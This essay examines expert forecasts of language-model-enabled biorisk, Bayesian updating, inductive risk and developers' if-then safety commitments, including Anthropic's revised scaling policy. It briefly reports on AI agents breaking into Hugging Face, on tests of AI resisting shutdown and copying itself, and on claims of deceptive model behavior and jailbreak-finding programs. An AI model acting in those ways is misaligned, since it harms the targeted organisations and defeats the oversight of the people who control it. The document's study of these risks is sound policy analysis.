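The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) calls its survey the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of bioweapons. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

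The institute then described 13 things that language models might be able to do by early 2026 and asked for a new estimate in each case. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's written test on laboratory problems.

| What the experts had to assume | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
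| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The top forecasters gave similar answers. At 0.3 percent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3 percent, and at 1.5 percent a year it is about 14 percent. The experts therefore expected a written test result to matter a lot, although skeptics had argued that such tests are a poor guide to laboratory work.

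The 0.4 percent figure supports the case for safeguards, but it combines two kinds. In one, companies keep leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks. In the other, the law requires DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. The second doesn't restrict AI models, so proponents of precaution can't credit the whole reduction to restrictions on models.

### A result that came five years early

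Most of the experts expected AI to match the best virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey ended, SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another of the 13 levels, on long written questions about creating biological threats.

TIME (2025) reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", but no expert had said this after seeing the test result. The headline combined a winter estimate with a spring finding, which is reasonable only if the experts would have stood by their estimate. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to find out. It does not appear to have published a second survey by late 2026, so nobody outside the institute knows whether these experts updated.

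The experts might have had good reasons to raise their estimates by less than they had said they would. An expert who expected AI to beat virologists in the 2030s may have imagined that models would also be far better at everything else by then, but the 2025 test score came without those other improvements. The laboratory trial published in February 2026 then found that models from mid-2025, a few months newer than o3, gave novices no clear advantage. An expert who had raised their estimate to 1.5 percent because of the test score could reasonably have lowered it part of the way after the trial.

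A later survey suggests that experts may not respond as strongly as they predict. For their study of the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues questioned a different group of experts and superforecasters in August 2025 or later, at least four months after SecureBio's result became public. Their question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, but the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 percent. If the first group's answers were a good guide to how people respond, the estimate should have been closer to 1.5 percent. This is weak evidence because the people were different and some may not have heard of SecureBio's result.

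### Before and after the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues did ask the same people twice, and the median estimate of the risk fell slightly after they learned the trial's result.

The 15 people whose predictions had been most accurate lowered their estimates as often as the other 50, even though the trial had surprised them less. In each group 40 percent did so, 6 people in the first and 20 in the second. Even the accurate group may have expected AI to help more than it did. Some people may also have moved toward the others' estimates, which they had seen, and the survey can't separate that effect from the effect of the trial. The institute could have separated the two by asking for a new estimate after the trial result and another after the group's answers.

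The forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance that novices could make a virus much more than their estimate of the chance of an outbreak. That is reasonable, because an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, and their definition of an outbreak included those caused by laboratory accidents.

The forecasters in the survey also estimated what the risk would be if the trial were repeated with 2026 models and half the people with AI completed the core tasks. Their median estimate was 1.3 percent. The experts in the earlier study had put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The two groups gave nearly the same answer to similar questions, which is some reason to think these estimates aren't arbitrary, although the same institute wrote both sets of questions.

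A result that large would surprise the experts. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of people with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They have also said how they would respond if they were wrong, so a repeat of the trial could show whether they respond that way.

### Judging very small probabilities

Before the trial, the middle half of the estimates that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. No one can tell from experience whose estimate is closest, because a quiet decade would be likely even at 1.5 percent a year. Man-made epidemics are too rare for researchers to score forecasters on them, as they can with elections.

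Comparing two estimates from the same person is probably more informative than either one alone. Someone who puts the risk ten times too high may still be right that one finding matters more than another. So the 2025 study is better evidence that experts took the virology test seriously than that the yearly risk is 0.3 percent.

*We don't know how concerned experts are*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that only 46 of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute invited finished the survey, or 3 percent. The institute had told them to expect it to take 5 to 15 hours, and people willing to spend that long on AI and epidemics may be more worried about them than the colleagues who declined. The post recommends giving the results little weight and prefers another survey, in which 13 of 25 invited experts took part. That response rate is much higher, but 13 people are too few to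 represent a whole field.

A reader of the post doubted that virologists are good judges of the risk from AI, and thought very few people know both subjects well. The experts were wrong by more than five years about the virology test, which supports that doubt. They may still be good judges of what such an AI would make possible, because that is a question about biology.

### Eight weeks of argument

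Before the biorisk study, the institute had tried a more direct way to find out what would change people's minds. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to decide beforehand which evidence would move each of them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that ran through April and May 2023 on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Such a catastrophe would be much larger than an act of misuse, but this dispute and the one over misuse both concern a disaster that has never happened.

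Eleven of the participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well and were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them. The other eleven, including nine superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in an earlier forecasting tournament. The institute called this second group skeptics, but "doubters" is clearer because it chose them for their low estimates, not for opposing restrictions.

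Over the eight weeks, the typical doubter spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent to summarize each other's views and look for findings that might narrow their disagreement. By the end, both groups could describe the other side's best arguments much as that side would.

This barely changed their estimates. The median doubter went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously since the release of GPT-4. They had learned this from news that came out during the project, not from the doubters.

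When the institute posted *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that if a case fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. But Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for such forecasting skill comes from questions about world politics over periods of up to two years. In the earlier tournament, the superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

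### The findings both groups said would move them

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 questions whose answers might settle part of the argument, mostly by 2030, and made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The doubters distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The worried group would become less worried if years passed without one.

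But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The change is small partly because a doubter who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't also expect a more than 10 percent chance of later raising it above 1 percent. If they did, their present estimate would have to be higher than 0.1 percent.

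A doubter can also change their mind a great deal without closing the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a doubter who puts the risk at 1 percent and thinks some finding has a 20 percent chance of appearing. The doubter's estimate rises to 3.4 percent if the finding appears and falls to 0.4 percent if it doesn't. The rise more than triples the estimate but leaves it far below 25 percent. When the institute measures the gap in percentage points, almost all of the convergence has to come from the worried side.

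Apart from the shared finding, the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group gave the most weight to findings from research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The doubters cared more about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group gave much weight to short-term economic effects or progress on many kinds of AI ability. Both already expected AI to outperform people at almost all intellectual work by 2100 (the median probability was 90 percent among the doubters and 88 percent among the worried group), so more progress on tests would mostly confirm what they agreed on.

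People who name the same finding can also mean different things by it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried person may imagine an AI that defies powerful governments, while a doubter may imagine something harmless that technically meets the definition. When each says how much the finding would change their view, they are describing their reactions to different events. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI would count if it only restarted copies of itself that someone had switched off, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters.

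The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 could have caused this sort of dispute. It was the kind of real demonstration the doubters had said they would respect, but breaking into a company is different from an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute does not appear to have asked the 22 participants what they thought of the breach, and most of their questions will not have answers until 2030.

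The two groups were closer on policy than you would expect from their forecasts. The median doubter saw a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32 percent for the median worried participant. But one doubter wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response should be the same at 1 percent as at 25 percent. People who disagree about the probability can still support the same restriction, and a study that collects only probabilities will miss this.

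### Forecasts that lag behind the tests

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. Repeated surveys can show whether the same people change their answers as evidence accumulates. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from the first time it repeated a question.

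The question was how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In the nine months to spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But the same nine months of news moved participants in different directions. Fifteen percent went up by more than one level, 11 percent went down by more than one, and the rest stayed within a level of their first answer.

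The panel also predicted how METR's measurements would change. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best model completes with 80 percent success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public predicted 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which exceeded the public's year-end prediction and nearly reached the experts'.

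These forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Models passed written tests sooner than they expected, but those whom Parry and colleagues questioned overestimated how much the models would help novices in the laboratory. The first error leads experts to understate biological risk and the second to overstate it, so an expert who corrected only one would still misjudge the danger.

Some panel questions ask people to predict what the panel will say in the future rather than what will happen. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* complained that it had misreported the answers to one such question, and the institute revised the text.

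The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

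The median expert also saw a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US government ordered controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the survey closed. The institute ruled that the order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the question's wording, but it means the score will leave out evidence about whether governments will step in.

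The panel's forecasts about cybercrime will be easier to check than estimates of epidemics. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's yearly totals will soon show whether the experts are roughly right about the size of the losses, but not how much of any increase came from AI. Nobody will know until 2030 which kind of progress occurred.

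The survey ended five weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. If the institute asked the same people the same questions again, it could see whether an actual attack by AI models had changed their views more than test scores do. Other news since June would also affect their answers, so the institute would need to ask for their reasons.

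## Could any finding short of a catastrophe be enough?

Surveys like the Forecasting Research Institute's measure how far a finding moves people, but not whether it moves them far enough to support a restriction. In principle, a finding can move people that far before any catastrophe happens, unless they will accept only a catastrophe as evidence.

### What would meet each demand

Evidential demands in this dispute are of five kinds, which differ in what would meet them.

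| Demand | What would meet it | Who has asked for something like it | Possible before a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe itself | An AI-enabled attack with mass casualties | NetChoice, if it meant its objection to Senate Bill 1047 as a condition for acting | No |
| A smaller attack | A real attack that investigators trace to someone's use of AI | Casado, on one reading of his comparison with internet worms | Yes, but someone gets hurt first |
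| A controlled demonstration | A trial in which people or models do a safe version of the dangerous task | The skeptics Ho and Berg described | Yes |
| Marginal risk | A comparison with what people can do without the model | 1a3orn; Kapoor and colleagues | Yes |
| A risk estimate | A probability and a size of loss that both sides accept | Peppin and colleagues came closest, by asking for analysis of the whole chain | Yes, if the sides can agree on a method |

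Some people demand a catastrophe as evidence without meaning to. Casper and colleagues borrow a remark from Oreskes and Conway that nobody can prove anything about the future, so anyone who insists on proof of a future disaster is asking to wait for it.

Even a catastrophe might not settle the dispute. Righetti describes the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins only as the suspected sender of the 2001 letters, and the 1977 influenza outbreak only as potentially the result of an accidental release. After an AI-enabled epidemic, investigators would have to find the attacker, show that the attacker had used a model, and show that the attack would have failed without it. The last step concerns marginal risk, so anyone who waits for a catastrophe would still need evidence of the fourth kind.

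Waiting for a smaller attack makes more sense in cyber than in biology. The 2025 spying campaign was a real attack with a known AI model, and people can use it to reason about larger ones. Past bioterrorists have mostly pursued agents that don't spread from person to person. If someone used a chatbot to plan a poisoning, that would meet the demand for a smaller attack but tell us little about whether a chatbot could help someone start an epidemic.

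### How far one finding should move two people

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false.

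Ruth, the skeptical columnist, thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a certain model, released without safeguards, would make a mass-casualty biological attack much more likely. Daniel, who has been warning about chatbots, puts the chance at 30 percent. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | 2% | 30% |
| After a finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 | 4% | 46% |
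| After a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 | 17% | 81% |
| If researchers look for the stronger finding and it doesn't appear | 0.4% | 8.5% |

Ruth starts with odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. The stronger finding multiplies them by 10, to about 0.2, a probability of 17 percent. A pass on a written test that half of harmless models also pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2. A ratio of 10 requires a finding that would be rare if the claim were false, such as a large gain in a realistic laboratory trial. The last row assumes that such a gain would appear 80 percent of the time if the claim were true and 8 percent if it were false.

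Ruth and Daniel agree on how much weight the strong finding deserves, and both update correctly, yet the gap between their probabilities grows from 28 percentage points to 64. The wider gap doesn't mean that either of them ignored the evidence, because Daniel's odds are 21 times Ruth's both before and after the finding. Ruth would need a finding with a likelihood ratio of 49 to reach an even chance. Two findings with a ratio of 10 each would take her to 67 percent, but only if they were independent, and two written tests with similar questions are not.

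Real disputes are harder because people also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Ruth may think that a harmless model would often produce the same trial result, perhaps because the task was easy. More work on the trial can settle that disagreement. But no single trial can settle the disagreement between 2 percent and 30 percent, because it comes from everything the two believed beforehand.

### What the action costs

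Ruth and Daniel can agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. Suppose acting would avert an expected loss of $10 billion if the claim is true. Acting is then worthwhile when the probability that the claim is true exceeds the cost of acting divided by $10 billion.

| Action | Cost | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the model | $50 million | 0.5% |
| A testing law | $1 billion | 10% |
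| A pause in development | $5 billion | 50% |

If Ruth puts the chance at 2 percent, she should support the safeguards before anyone runs a trial. If she opposes them and says the evidence is too thin, she actually puts the chance below 0.5 percent, or she thinks the safeguards cost more or would achieve less than the table assumes. Knowing which would help Daniel.

The strong finding raises Ruth's estimate to 17 percent, so she should now support the testing law but still oppose the pause. Daniel, at 81 percent, supports both. Ruth has applied one standard to two actions with very different burdens, and a heavier burden can excuse asking for more evidence. Daniel may still feel that she changed her standard, because she accepted the trial as good enough for the law and then called it too weak for a pause. But he also opposed the pause when his own estimate was 30 percent.

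The table assumes that each action would avert the whole loss. If a pause bound only one country's developers and averted a fifth of the loss, it would save at most $2 billion and cost $5 billion, so even certainty about the danger would not justify it. Schneier reached this position in August 2026, and stronger evidence of danger can't refute it.

The assumed loss matters just as much. If it were $100 billion, the pause would be worthwhile at any probability above 5 percent. Daniel would have supported the pause from the start, and the strong finding would have persuaded Ruth as well.

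### Inductive risk

Philosophers use "inductive risk" to mean the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how sure we need to be of a claim before accepting it depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want strong evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but we can accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

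Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives examples from ordinary institutions. An emergency room treats many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out not to have one, because sending home someone who is having one is much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

The two sides of the AI dispute disagree about which mistake is worse. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", which reflects the same concern about acting wrongly that courts have. Proponents of precaution, like emergency rooms, worry more about failing to act. Neither side is being unscientific, but an argument that seems to be about the quality of a trial may really be about this disagreement.

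The choice of which mistake to avoid also affects how researchers report trials. Their usual 5 percent standard for a significant result is a convention, and Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about such levels. The February 2026 laboratory trial had less than an even chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so by following the convention the researchers guarded much more carefully against a false alarm than against a missed danger. That balance is more reasonable in a study of belt buckles, where a missed effect would do little harm, than in a study of whether chatbots help people make viruses.

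An old objection to Rudner is that scientists should report only how probable a claim is, and leave officials to decide what to do about it. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is that high, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Douglas adds that researchers choose which mistake is worse even earlier, when they decide what to count as data. For example, in a study published in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined slides of the rats' livers and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Maine used an industry-sponsored re-examination to weaken its water-quality standards.

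Trials with AI involve similar choices. For example, when Rodriguez and colleagues counted the novices' plans for the DNA task again, manual skill looked like a smaller obstacle.

Philosophers still disagree about how much Rudner proved. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but reaches the same conclusion about scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

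Inductive risk is open to abuse. If the harm a mistake would do can change how much evidence a person needs, someone who dislikes a policy can always say they need more. The odds calculation offers some protection because it separates how strong the evidence is from how much is needed to act. Ruth may fairly demand a higher probability before she supports a pause than before she supports safeguards, but it would be unfair for her to lower the likelihood ratio she gives the trial because its supporters want a pause.

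### From a trial result to an estimate of deaths

The fifth kind of demand, an agreed estimate, needs a way to get from a laboratory result to a number of deaths. Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI offers one. It covers a single danger, an epidemic that one person or a group of up to five starts without direction from a state or a terrorist organization, and that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

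| Quantity | Biology doctorates | Other science graduates | Everyone else | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Low |
| Share of those who would get past practical obstacles, such as the police | 65% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million | Low |
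| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

By this estimate, about 89,000 people could already carry out such an attack, and the chance that someone does so and starts an epidemic is 0.15 percent a year. The expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year. (The rounded figures don't multiply to exactly these totals, because Righetti ran simulations over a range of values for each quantity.)

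He then supposes that a randomized trial shows AI raises the share of science graduates who can make influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points, and that judges rate the attack plans graduates write with AI as satisfactory. The number of capable people would rise to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1 percent, and the expected toll to 14,000 deaths. The chance of an epidemic would rise less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people are less likely than the biologists to try to cause one. At the $8.75 million per life that a US agency uses, the extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion a year, the amount OpenAI uses to define severe harm.

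The rise from 1 to 11 percent in the share of graduates who could make the virus is the only change that comes from the trial. Righetti judged that AI would also double trained biologists' success rate, and that twice as many non-biologists would try once they knew they were more likely to succeed. A rough calculation from his figures suggests that without the extra attempts, the risk would rise four- to fivefold instead of sevenfold. He left the practical obstacles unchanged in his estimate. AI would help people past them, but he reasoned that the people who reached them only because of AI would be less able than those who reach them today.

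The figures for people's intentions are the weakest. Righetti estimated how many people would attempt epidemic terrorism by comparing it with rare crimes. Past attempts to obtain biological and similar weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and plots against American presidents suggested about 0.1. Some of the experts he surveyed gave figures as high as 100, but he suspected they had misread the question. The 20 percent chance that a release becomes an epidemic combines three judgments and draws heavily on private conversations. He sensibly withheld the details because they might help an attacker, but skeptics therefore can't check them, just as 1a3orn couldn't check Anthropic's unpublished data.

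Righetti estimates that the present yearly risk is between 0.02 and 1.4 percent, and that after the two findings it would be between 0.15 and 12.75 percent. But his model is more reliable for estimating how much a finding multiplies the risk than how large the risk is. If a hundredth as many people would try as he assumed, both estimates would fall to a hundredth, but the risk would still rise sevenfold. The extra loss would then be about $1 billion a year, which would justify $50 million of safeguards but not a $5 billion pause.

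Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 2,000 expected deaths a year now and 8,000 after the findings. The extra loss would be roughly $50 billion a year, half of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. So people who broadly accept the method can still disagree about whether a finding crosses a threshold that matters for policy.

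Under the model, a trial that finds no benefit from AI also counts as evidence. In the February 2026 trial, people with AI did slightly worse on the three core tasks than people without it. By a rough calculation, that result would be unlikely if the true gain were more than about 7 percentage points, so mid-2025 AI models probably fell short of Righetti's 10. The comparison is loose, because his trial would run for three months instead of eight weeks and would ask people to complete the whole procedure. Still, a proponent of precaution who uses the model should accept that the trial gives no reason to move from Righetti's lower estimate to his higher one, at least for mid-2025 AI models.

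### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on numbers like these when the feared event is human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. The third is to trust the forecaster's judgment, which they call guesswork when the forecaster has little evidence to go on.

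A good track record doesn't help, they argue, because it can't reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. But with one common scoring method, researchers would need about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure which of the two was better.

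They also argue that a government can legitimately limit people's freedom only if it gives them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They conclude that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough and that the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction. Righetti, who takes the biological danger seriously, quoted this passage in a footnote to his essay for Planned Obsolescence as a reason to design tests that could legitimately justify burdensome measures.

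The objection applies less to biological and cyber misuse than to extinction. Natural epidemics give Righetti's model a record to draw on for the number of deaths, and laboratory trials can measure how many people could make a virus. Cyberattacks happen every day. But his estimates of who would try and whether a release would spread rely on the kind of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Experience won't correct those judgments soon, because a decade without a catastrophe is likely under both his lower and his higher estimate.

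Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones and of tests that measure how differently people do their jobs with AI, which is close to what an uplift trial measures. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The safeguards in Ruth and Daniel's example meet the first condition but not the second. They are worthwhile whether the risk is 2 percent or 30 percent, so nobody has to decide who is right, but they would not be worthwhile if the risk were negligible. Only the more expensive actions depend on risk estimates that nobody can defend very well.

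Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restrictions are unnecessary, but one reader replied that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader added that governments should also check that their policies would be good enough if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in a footnote. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people are using high estimates, not low ones, to argue for limits on freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who must justify a restriction, but it doesn't make the low estimates more accurate.

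### Positions that no evidence can move

If the imagined loss is large enough, almost any cost is worthwhile. The $5 billion pause would be worthwhile if the probability of a $10 trillion loss were above 0.05 percent, or if the probability of an infinite loss were above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. Someone who reasons this way needs no evidence to support the pause, and no null result could change their mind.

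The same reasoning can support the opposite policy. A pause might delay a vaccine that would have stopped some future plague, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. Basing the loss on observed events helps but doesn't remove the problem. In most of the sources Righetti compared, the average toll of an epidemic is between 1 and 4.5 million deaths. Without the rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to 0.4 to 1.1 million.

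A skeptic can be just as immovable. If Ruth put the chance of danger at exactly zero, her odds would stay at zero whatever she multiplied them by. If she said she could learn nothing from any trial, test or attack, she would be giving every possible finding a likelihood ratio of 1, so her odds would never change.

Daniel would be doing the same if he said that every possible result was what he would expect from a dangerous model. Neither could then consistently cite a favorable trial as evidence.

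## Can the two sides agree on a test in advance?

People on either side who are willing to change their minds can show it by writing down, before a test begins, which result would matter and what they would do about it. If a skeptic then asks for more evidence, everyone can see that the standard has changed. A proponent of precaution will have named a result that would count against the warning. AI companies have made promises of roughly this form since 2023.

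### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will be held back until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

In his main example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. In his notes, he suggests that the person might have a college education but no relevant expertise, about $50,000 and six months, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store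 it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

People can accept this promise without agreeing about the danger. People who expect the ability to appear soon also expect the safeguards to come soon, while people who think it will never appear expect to pay for little beyond the tests.

The promise has to be made before the results are known. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise made in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed deceptive behavior, and argues that models have since met that condition. They may have, but anyone who chooses the condition today already knows whether models met it. A skeptic could just as easily choose one that models have not met.

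By 2024 three companies had policies of this kind. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Anthropic tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. Google DeepMind named thresholds but would decide case by case which safeguards each one required.

Karnofsky warned that developers would probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. He therefore suggested that they leave a buffer and act when tests show a model getting close to the threshold. Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025. A buffer makes sense as protection, but it doesn't demonstrate the danger to a skeptic.

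### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On February 24, 2026, the company published a new version without that promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Second, governments had done little. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible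 for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

The old policy changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without something like it the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks as they are. The thresholds were also supposed to build agreement about the risks, but they mostly failed to do so. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would cross early enough for companies to prevent the danger but late enough for governments to believe in it. He expected a long "grey zone" between those two points, in which a company that paused alone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

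The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that finding would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, and the company itself made the judgment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, report this as one of Anthropic's own arguments for the change. It is a good argument against letting a company judge a test when it would bear the consequences of the result. Dropping the required safeguards or pause removes that incentive, but it also removes the commitment to act if a model reaches the threshold.

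Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of public safety goals, which it does not treat as binding. It committed to keeping its existing biological safeguards regardless of what competitors do. Stronger measures became recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund were at first somewhat critical of the rewrite. They thought a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that reporting unacceptable risk but releasing the model anyway would not. They warned that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework". But they had always doubted that the company would pause. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. On balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company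 wouldn't keep.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Karnofsky wished people would judge the changes on their merits, because the field changes quickly and a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong thing.

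Anthropic changed the rule before any model had triggered a pause, which is better than changing it afterward. But Karnofsky also wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and people deserve more suspicion when they revise a rule that is about to constrain them. The thresholds have kept changing, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

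One of the new public goals is a small-scale example of a test agreed in advance. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological filters that would match everyone in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal as completed on October 6, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The company named the measure, the comparison and the deadline beforehand, but it also judged the result itself.

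### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, it paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept on hold until August 28 its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) describe these steps.

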